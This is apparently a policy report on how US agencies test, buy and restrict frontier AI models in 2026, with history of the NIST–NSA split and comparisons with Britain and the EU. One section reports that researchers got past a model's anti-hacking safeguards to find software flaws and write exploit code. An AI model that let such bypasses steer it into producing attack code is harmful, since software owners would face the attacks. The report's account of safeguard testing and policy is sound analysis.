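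As a customer, an agency can also refuse to buy until a developer fixes a fault, while CAISI can only recommend the fix. Eight companies agreed to supply the department's classified networks within about two months of the Anthropic designation, though many may have wanted the business anyway.

The government could use this power without making the buyer the tester, for example by buying only models that CAISI has examined. NSPM-11 doesn't call for this. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, so at least one supplier might accept such a condition. But the condition might improve only the version the government buys and leave the public version unchanged.

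### Which surveillance laws apply

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because "all lawful uses" allows a great deal. No single law governs what an agency may do with a frontier model and Americans' data. The rules depend mainly on how the agency got the data:

| Source of the data | Main rule | Court approval |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a particular person in the United States | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) | Normally needed for each target |
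| Targeting foreigners abroad through American companies | Section 702 of FISA, which Congress must periodically renew | Needed for the procedures, not for each target |
| Collecting communications abroad | Mainly Executive Order 12333 | Generally not needed |
| Buying data from brokers | Mostly the agencies' own policies | Generally not needed |

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, also applies. But agencies can get a lot of information about Americans without a warrant, for example when an American writes to a foreigner whom the NSA is watching. Under Section 702, the government has collected the communications of thousands, and potentially millions, of Americans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*.

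These rules limit how agencies collect, keep, search and share data, but they set few limits on what a model can work out from data an agency already holds legally. An analyst might need days to piece together one person's movements and friendships from purchased phone records, while a model could do it for a whole city. Congress wrote most of these laws when the time this work took analysts was itself some protection.

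OpenAI's contract with the department refers to the same laws. In March OpenAI added a ban on domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). But the original clause forbids only "unconstrained" monitoring, as consistent with existing authorities, and the department can change some of its own policies. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a critic who saw nothing in the published terms to stop it from doing so.

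NSPM-11 doesn't narrow the rules much. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which the law already forbade. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and it orders a classified annex and further rules for AI on national security systems.

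Hegseth replied to Anthropic that a company shouldn't have a veto over the military. He has a point, because the public can't vote out a supplier, and a supplier's terms can change with its management. But this is a reason for Congress to update the law, and it doesn't show that the present law is adequate.

OpenAI's contract also shows that a developer can separate testing from use. The department affirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Under those terms, OpenAI could let the NSA test an unreleased model, and the NSA would still need a later agreement to use the model for spying.

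Testing a model's hacking ability doesn't require anyone's private messages, so the government could easily keep Americans' data out of those tests, though neither the June order nor NSPM-11 requires it to. Keeping that data out would be harder in tests of how well a model analyses intelligence, because the most realistic test material is real intercepts, and some of those contain Americans' messages.

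## What other powers does the Commerce Department have over AI?

The Commerce Department has less reason than the Defense Department to want a powerful model for itself, because it doesn't fight wars or conduct espionage, but it has far more power over AI companies than its testing work suggests. Ten days after the June 2026 order made it a consultant on classified tests, it took two of the world's most capable models off the market by restricting their export. It also promotes American AI to foreign buyers, writes technical standards and takes part in the administration's campaign against state AI laws.

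| Power | Legal basis | Can it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, when the developer ships chips abroad or runs foreign data centres |
| Export controls on models | The same act, though lawyers dispute how far it reaches | Yes, by letter to a single company. No general rule is in force |
| AI export promotion | Executive order of July 2025 | No, but Commerce can withhold its support |
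| NIST standards | NIST's founding law and a 2020 act on AI | No, unless another law or a contract adopts them |
| Review of state AI laws | Executive order of December 2025 | No. It puts pressure on states |
| Reporting rule, proposed in 2024 and never adopted | Defense Production Act | It would have required reports |

### Chips and rented computing power

The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Since October 2022 it has used them to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

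A company that can't buy the chips can still rent time on them in another country. BIS tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same rules apply to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.

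"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

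That isn't much by the standards of frontier AI. At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Biden administration wanted developers to report training runs to the government. A Chinese company could rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high, though companies with American parents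 are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

These rules apply to companies such as Microsoft and Google when they sell computing power overseas, but don't limit what they train or release in the United States.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce holds the legal power, but other parts of the administration can evidently decide how to use it.

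### Earlier plans to cover models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put the weights of some advanced closed models on its control list for the first time. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chips and models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the control on weights.

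In its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration also sought information from developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government question companies about industries that matter to national defence. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or owning a computing cluster above a set size. Developers would have had to disclose their safety test results and how they protected their weights, but they wouldn't have needed approval to release a model.

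Trump rescinded the 2023 order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and BIS never adopted the reporting rule. The rule would have legally required developers to give the government test results that they now share only if they choose to.

So when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Commerce was enforcing no general rule on AI models. It acted by letter instead.

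### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's action was a licence requirement, though news reports described it as a ban on foreign users. American users also lost access as a result.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, which only a small group of Glasswing partners could use. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

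At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce, signed by Lutnick and addressed to Amodei. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," Lutnick wrote (News Times 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). Anthropic needed the licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

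- Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and needs no public consultation.

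A "foreign person" includes anyone in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

| Date | Event |
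|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 18 June | Four House members, two from each party, ask Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sues |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
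| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days. The exemption of 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". His final letter based the withdrawal of the controls on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" and that the letter sets no criteria for doing so. The law firm represented Legion, but the letter's wording supports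 this reading.

#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened before the letter. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws.

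Anthropic later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Commerce has published no evidence against Anthropic's result, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

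Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

That is hard to reconcile with what BIS told Congress. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were so strong, its tests seem a poor reason to pull the model. Transformer's sources had said CAISI played only a peripheral role. BIS might have used some of CAISI's results without asking for its recommendation, or CAISI might have changed its mind once it saw the details.

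The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler said Commerce can send "is informed" letters without their approval.

### Is using a model an export?

When a person in Toronto uses Fable, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. Commerce had to treat this as an export of the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that doing so stretches the meaning of "export" considerably.

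The biggest difficulty is that BIS told companies, in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS doesn't already have it. Even the November chip rule works around the problem by controlling the chips in the data centre, rather than treating the customer's use of them as an export.

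Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations already treat a similar case as something other than an export. Although giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code counts as an export, giving them the version that computers run does not, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source.

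In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and he thought this might include attack code that a model writes. On that theory, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers. To restrict the whole model, it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers.

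The order's geographic reach is harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepted that foreign military intelligence services might want these models, but it knew of no precedent for using that danger to restrict every foreign person in the world. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

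No court ruled on these questions. Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next developer to receive such a letter would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying at once and risking criminal penalties by relying on an untested legal argument.

### Compulsory power beside voluntary testing

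Anthropic had worked with the US government and the UK institute on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It still lost the model three days after release, so a developer can't treat taking part in voluntary tests as clearance.

Refusing to take part looks even riskier. S&P Global reported that, in the same July testimony, Kessler warned that BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the process in the June order, and said companies now knew this. The order can't be read as authorising a mandatory licence, but Kessler, who heads BIS, was citing a possible licence requirement under another law as a reason to volunteer.

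After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff to help evaluators and computing power for government tests. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years, so Commerce was not responsible for all of it. But Anthropic made these promises in the same post where it announced the end of the controls, and Lutnick had made the company's cooperation on future releases a condition of ending them.

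There is a good argument for some compulsory power. Under a voluntary scheme, officials can only object if a developer releases a model that will help almost anyone attack a hospital. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

Export controls are a poor substitute for such a law because they depend on nationality. Under the June letter, an American criminal could have used Fable but a British hospital could not. Export controls also probably don't cover open-weight models, whose release can't be reversed, because the regulations exempt widely published software.

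Commerce could at least make the controls more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary category covering any model above a stated technical threshold. Every developer would face the same rule. Instead, the public evidence of Anthropic's good standing is Lutnick's opinion. In September, he said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick*, 2026).

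### Exports, standards and state laws

While BIS restricts some AI exports, another part of Commerce tries to increase them. A July 2025 executive order required the department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. After consulting other departments, Commerce selects the priority packages, which receive diplomatic help from the government and preferential access to federal loans, guarantees and insurance. No developer has to apply, and every package must still comply with export controls.

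NIST's standards are voluntary too. In 2020 Congress told NIST to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published the first version in January 2023. The framework advises organisations on how to identify, measure and reduce risks such as bias and security failures. There is no penalty for ignoring it, but other bodies can give it legal force. For example, a contract can require an organisation to follow it, and a Texas law helps companies that follow it defend themselves in court. The commerce secretary can also make some of NIST's computer security standards compulsory for federal agencies, but not for the companies that build models.

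The December 2025 order on state AI laws gave the Commerce Department two jobs, both due by 11 March 2026. The department had to publish a list of state AI laws it considered onerous, including any that the Justice Department should challenge in court. It also had to set conditions on a $42 billion programme of broadband grants. As far as federal law allowed, states with onerous AI laws would lose any grant money left over after they had built their networks.

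Neither job lets Commerce cancel a state law, which would take Congress or a court. But the order has the department work against some of the few rules that bind frontier developers. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have begun to require disclosures and incident reports from these developers. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

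### Can a promoter also be a referee?

Suppose Commerce picks an export package built around an American model, and CAISI then finds that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass. The secretary who wants the sale is also in charge of CAISI. He could hold back the report, or ask CAISI to spend the month testing a rival Chinese model, without ordering anyone to change a score.

Commerce's roles in evaluating AI models and promoting exports are already closely linked. Nearly two fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce, including ones on both model evaluation and export promotion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. CAISI, which evaluates models for Commerce, also has a mandate to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

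There is some evidence that BIS has been reluctant to police exports. By July 2026 it hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global reported. But this may have had more to do with diplomacy towards China than with pleasing American companies.

The Fable episode suggests that Commerce doesn't always put sales first, because it shut down a leading American product worldwide. But the episode isn't much evidence of impartial policing either. Commerce acted against one company, which was already fighting the Defense Department, over an ability that Anthropic also found in its competitors' models.

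Because of their conflicts of interest, Commerce could call a risky model safe to help it sell, and the NSA could leave flaws unrepaired so that it can use them.

Commerce's defenders can reply that companies cooperate more readily with a body that doesn't regulate them, as five developers have with CAISI. This argument has been weaker since June 2026. CAISI still can't punish anyone, but it answers to the secretary who signed the Fable letter, and Kessler has told Congress that the department relies on CAISI to assess models. A careful developer will now assume that whatever it shows CAISI could reach BIS. Moving the testers to another department would only partly solve this problem, since the NSA or anyone else could pass a worrying result to BIS.

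NIST's reputation is the better defence. Companies and foreign governments use its measurements because it has no product to sell and publishes methods that others can check. If CAISI gave an American model a flattering score, outside researchers could repeat the test and expose it. That protection depends on publication, which the White House has restricted. Politics can also affect what NIST chooses to measure, even if it measures honestly. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

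## How have earlier and foreign governments divided similar work?

In the 1980s, the Commerce Department and the NSA disagreed about who should set security rules for the government's unclassified computers. Congress gave the job to Commerce, but within 15 months the two agencies had reached an agreement that returned some influence to the NSA. Britain has assigned frontier model testing to a civilian institute with close ties to its intelligence agencies.

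### The 1984 directive

Congress put Commerce in charge of federal computer standards in 1965. The department's National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, started a computer security programme in 1973. It produced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for unclassified information that banks also adopted. The NSA was responsible for securing classified systems.

On 17 September 1984, President Reagan changed this with a national security directive, NSDD-145, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It extended the NSA's authority to "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. The reasoning was that a foreign spy could uncover secrets by collecting enough harmless facts.

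Under the directive, the NSA director could "review and approve all standards" for the security of government computers and telecommunications. Commerce could still issue computer security standards, but only those approved by a steering group of senior officials, on which it had no seat. Commerce had a vote on a lower committee, but an assistant defence secretary chaired it, and defence and intelligence agencies held 12 of its 22 votes.

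The NSA seems to have had a large part in writing these rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's history, *Computer Security Act of 1987*, quotes a later memo in which an assistant to the NSA director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the Bureau of Standards from the work.

In June 1985, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*. Opposition grew after October 1986, when National Security Adviser John Poindexter defined "sensitive" information to include anything that affected "other federal government interests", such as economic, agricultural and law enforcement data.

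### The arguments in Congress

Rep. Dan Glickman of Kansas had introduced a modest bill on computer security training in 1985. Rep. Jack Brooks of Texas and his Government Operations Committee turned it into a civilian alternative to the directive, and the NSA fought it. An internal CIA memo, *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), described the NSA's strategy as "one of delay in the hope that time will run out". That version of the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House at the end of the session, and Glickman had to start again in January 1987.

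The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) summarises the hearings. Lt. Gen. William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that the bill would create a second set of experts to do what his agency already did. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who chaired the lower committee, pointed out that civilian cabinet members sat at the top of the structure, so the military wasn't really in control.

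Odom had a good argument about expertise, and supporters of the bill mostly accepted it. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the NSA had technical skills his agency was unlikely to acquire. Milton Socolar (1987), giving the GAO's view in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, backed civilian control but warned that the Bureau would need to become much more capable.

The critics mainly worried about what the NSA would do with its authority. Brooks told the committee, "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything." Kammer said Poindexter's definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on. The head of Mead Data Central, which sold access to public information through its NEXIS database, feared that the NSA would restrict what his company could sell. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union said the NSA had no public charter, so people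 would have no way to overturn its decisions.

Banks objected to the NSA's announcement that it wouldn't recertify DES after 1988. A BankAmerica manager said the announcement had slowed work on protecting electronic payments. The banks were relying on a government standard that an agency with other priorities could undermine.

The evidence about computer crime also weakened the NSA's claim to lead. The GAO had surveyed 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable, with adequate training at only two. Other studies found that the culprits were often government employees. The NSA's knowledge of how foreign spies intercept communications wouldn't have helped much against insider fraud, such as a clerk issuing himself benefit cheques.

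The White House withdrew Poindexter's definition in March 1987. The committee still wanted a law, because officials could write another directive without public notice or debate.

One late proposal would have kept the Bureau nominally in charge but required it to use technical guidelines written by the NSA. The Government Operations Committee refused, seeing that this would leave the Bureau with little besides locks and office procedures, according to *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that then served Congress.

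### The 1987 act and the 1989 agreement

Reagan signed the bill on 8 January 1988. U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) divided the work as follows:

- The Bureau wrote security standards for sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. Classified systems and certain military and intelligence systems stayed outside its authority.
- The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as the Bureau itself judged that they suited civilian needs.
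- The commerce secretary could make the standards binding. Only the president could overrule the secretary. He couldn't delegate that power, and he had to notify two congressional committees and publish his decision.
- A twelve-member advisory board, with at least one member from the NSA, advised the Bureau and reported to Congress.

If the NSA disliked a finished standard, it could therefore still win, but only by persuading the president to overrule Commerce in public.

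In March 1989 the directors of the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry out the act. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, said the memorandum provided "a structure for discussions" when national security and civilian interests conflicted.

That structure was a working group of six, three from each agency. The group would review, before public disclosure, all security techniques that NIST planned to develop for sensitive information. If the agencies couldn't settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the defence and commerce secretaries, who could refer it to the president through the National Security Council. No action could be taken on the matter until the disagreement was resolved.

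The rule against acting during a dispute favoured whichever side wanted to block something, even though the six members might look evenly balanced. NIST wanted to publish standards, so the NSA could often get its way by waiting.

Two months later the GAO objected. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress that the NSA would keep "an influence the act was designed to diminish". The agreement let the NSA go privately to the president before any standard existed, so the public notice Congress had required might never be given. It also committed NIST to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer products without retesting the products.

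NIST replied that the working group would review only proposed research and had no power to approve standards. Socolar thought that even this review would let the NSA hold up projects that NIST considered worthwhile. The agencies sent Congress a letter of clarification in December 1989, but as far as the Office of Technology Assessment knew, they had not changed the agreement itself by 1994.

The NSA's defence of early review was reasonable. Once NIST proposes an encryption method in public, anyone can use it, including the people the NSA spies on, even if the president later vetoes it. Officials from both agencies also said that nobody had ever used the act's formal appeal, and took this as a sign of a good relationship. But the appeal would also go unused if the NSA had already stopped the proposals it disliked.

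#### The digital signature standard

NIST's work on digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, suggests that the critics were at least partly right. The Bureau asked for suitable methods in 1982 and then dropped the project at the NSA's request, according to a GAO investigation cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. NIST tried again in 1989 through the working group, whose members initially preferred RSA, a method that could both sign and encrypt messages. The group ended up with a signature-only technique developed with NSA funding.

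NIST also had reason to avoid RSA because the algorithm was patented and NIST wanted a standard that people could use for free. The NSA said the released documents gave an incomplete picture of the discussions. Still, the delay clearly frustrated someone at NIST, where an October 1990 memo put off the patent questions until "we ever get our NSA problem settled" (Banisar, 1993). Commerce issued the standard in May 1994, 12 years after the first request.

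NIST was in a weak position to resist. In the 1988 fiscal year it had $1 million and 17 staff for computer security. By 1994 it had $4.4 million and about 38 staff, plus roughly $2 million from other agencies. About 30% of its computer security money therefore came from outside its own budget, mainly from the Defense Department, which it was supposed to be independent of. CAISI's budget is similarly small for its task.

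Legal authority also did not guarantee that civilian agencies became more secure. The act required them to write security plans for NIST and the NSA to review, and GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) found that the process had limited impact.

### The Clipper chip

The next dispute was about products that private citizens would buy. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in if they had legal authorisation. The government would keep a copy of each chip's secret key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. NIST held one part and the Treasury the other.

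NIST published the standard, but the NSA had designed the cipher and kept it classified. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Congress that a Commerce standard seemed to be "under the effective control of a Department of Defense agency". The NSA's director described his staff as technical advisers to NIST and the FBI, and said much of the discussion had taken place in the 1989 working group.

The secrecy also hid mistakes. In June 1994 the press reported that a researcher had found a flaw in the part of the system meant to let police identify the right key. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a more open review would have revealed such problems before the government issued the standard. Private buyers could choose other products, and few wanted Clipper. The administration was looking for alternatives by July 1994.

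### The division that survived

The basic division from 1987 has nonetheless lasted. In July 1990 the White House issued National Security Directive 42, which confined the NSA director's role to national security systems. In a 1991 bulletin, NIST told agencies to come to it for help with unclassified systems and explained that the NSA's duties were in the classified directive.

In 1994 the staff of a new Security Policy Board tried again to change the division of responsibility. They proposed one committee for classified and sensitive unclassified systems, under the Defense Department and the White House budget office. The NSA would have supplied the secretariat, but EPIC overstates the plan by describing it as merging everything under NSA control. Senior computer security managers from the civilian agencies objected unanimously. The board's staff later called the plan a starting point for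 discussion, and in 1995 Congress reaffirmed the existing division.

In 2002 Congress replaced the 1987 act with the Federal Information Security Management Act, which it updated in 2014. NIST still writes the standards for ordinary federal systems, and the NSA director still oversees national security systems. Since 2022 the NSA has also been able to issue binding instructions for those systems, as CISA does for civilian agencies.

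The statute protected NIST's formal authority for almost four decades, despite several attempts to take it away, but the Dual_EC affair showed that it did less to protect NIST's judgement.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain first set up a civilian body to test AI models, then linked it to the intelligence agencies. That body, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as a government taskforce in 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release.

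The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can therefore hire specialists in hacking, biology and AI safeguards without borrowing them from an intelligence agency, an option NIST did not have in the 1980s.

Developers give the British institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, as they do CAISI. The two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model that December. The British institute's access has ranged from less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weeks for Fable 5.

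Unlike CAISI, the institute has kept publishing its results, though not all of them, since some would help an attacker. It also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so outsiders can repeat some of its work.

#### Links to GCHQ

The institute has always had ties to the intelligence agencies. The original taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they told it to work more closely with the national security community and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

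Its main partner on hacking is the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses and the public on defence. The centre is part of GCHQ, so Britain, like the United States, combines spying with defence. GCHQ said in 2018 that it starts from a preference for disclosing software flaws, and that the head of the cyber centre chairs the committee overseeing those decisions. GCHQ runs the process, whereas the American board includes Commerce and other civilian departments. A separate commissioner, normally a senior judge, provides outside oversight.

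The institute has good reason to tell the cyber centre about any serious flaw, so putting it in a technology ministry doesn't keep its findings from spies. The terms on which it shares developers' models and results with GCHQ aren't public. But Britain's arrangement clearly gives a civilian body its own relationship with developers and its own copy of the results.

The British institute also has weaknesses that the Computer Security Act addressed for NIST. No statute establishes the institute, so a minister can change its mission. The government did this in 2025, when it renamed the institute and announced that it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. A similar change happened at CAISI that year.

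Britain's success in getting access may not transfer easily to Washington either. A company can show the British institute an alarming model with little fear that Britain will take it off the world market, but CAISI answers to the secretary who did that to Fable 5. Britain's access also depends on American policy, because the June export controls covered every foreign country, with no published exception for the institute.

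### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a civilian regulator that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It has no national security mandate, and the act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers, but developers don't have to hand over a model before they release it. They must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or when they know it will, which gives the office early notice of powerful models. Developers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice also send a safety report around the time of launch.

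### From protecting systems to seeing products first

In 1987 Congress could divide responsibility fairly clearly because it was dividing up computer systems. NIST's side got systems such as payroll, and the NSA's got systems for military intelligence. A frontier model can't be sorted that way, because the same model might help a hospital fix its software, the NSA enter a foreign network and a criminal attack the hospital. Both agencies have a legitimate reason to test it, so copying the 1987 division would leave the main dispute unsettled.

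Timing also matters more now. Everyone can read a published security standard on the same day, and NIST loses nothing if the NSA reads it too, but early access to an unreleased model is valuable in itself. The model also belongs to a company, which can refuse to share it. In 1987 Congress could order federal agencies to follow NIST's standards, and neither the act nor the 1989 agreement depended on a developer agreeing to hand over its most valuable product.

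The 1989 agreement comes closest to the present problem, because it gave the NSA an early look at another body's work. NIST officials agreed to stop whenever the NSA objected, though they could have allowed the early look and kept the power to proceed. The June 2026 order has no such freeze, and a developer can legally release its model on day 31. But the export controls on Fable 5 and the request to hold back GPT-5.6 had a similar effect, and neither had the 1989 agreement's 60-day limit on the first stage of a dispute.

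The argument about expertise favours the NSA more now than it did in the 1980s, when the NSA claimed authority over agencies whose worst problems were dishonest staff and poor training. The June order concerns how well a model can hack, which the NSA knows a great deal about. Industry is also less hostile than it was in 1987, since Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily took their cryptography findings to the agency.

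Still, the NSA knew more about cryptography than NIST did in 1989, which is why NIST found it so hard to disagree. The British institute can check more for itself because it has the money and staff to run its own tests. A civilian agency that depended on the NSA for experts or on the Defense Department for funding would have trouble doing the same, whatever authority its statute gave it.

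## How is responsibility divided now, and what are the alternatives?

Britain has one institute that tests models and deals with their developers. As of December 2026, at least four bodies share that work in Washington. The NSA director designates covered models, CAISI tests models under its own agreements, the Office of the National Cyber Director handles the lists of trusted partners, and BIS can take a model off the market by letter. Since October, a White House task force has also been working out what the policy should be.

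### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. It reports to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it and has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency
- Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who wrote the memo against Anthropic
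- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department

According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the force, and David Sacks takes part as an outsider.

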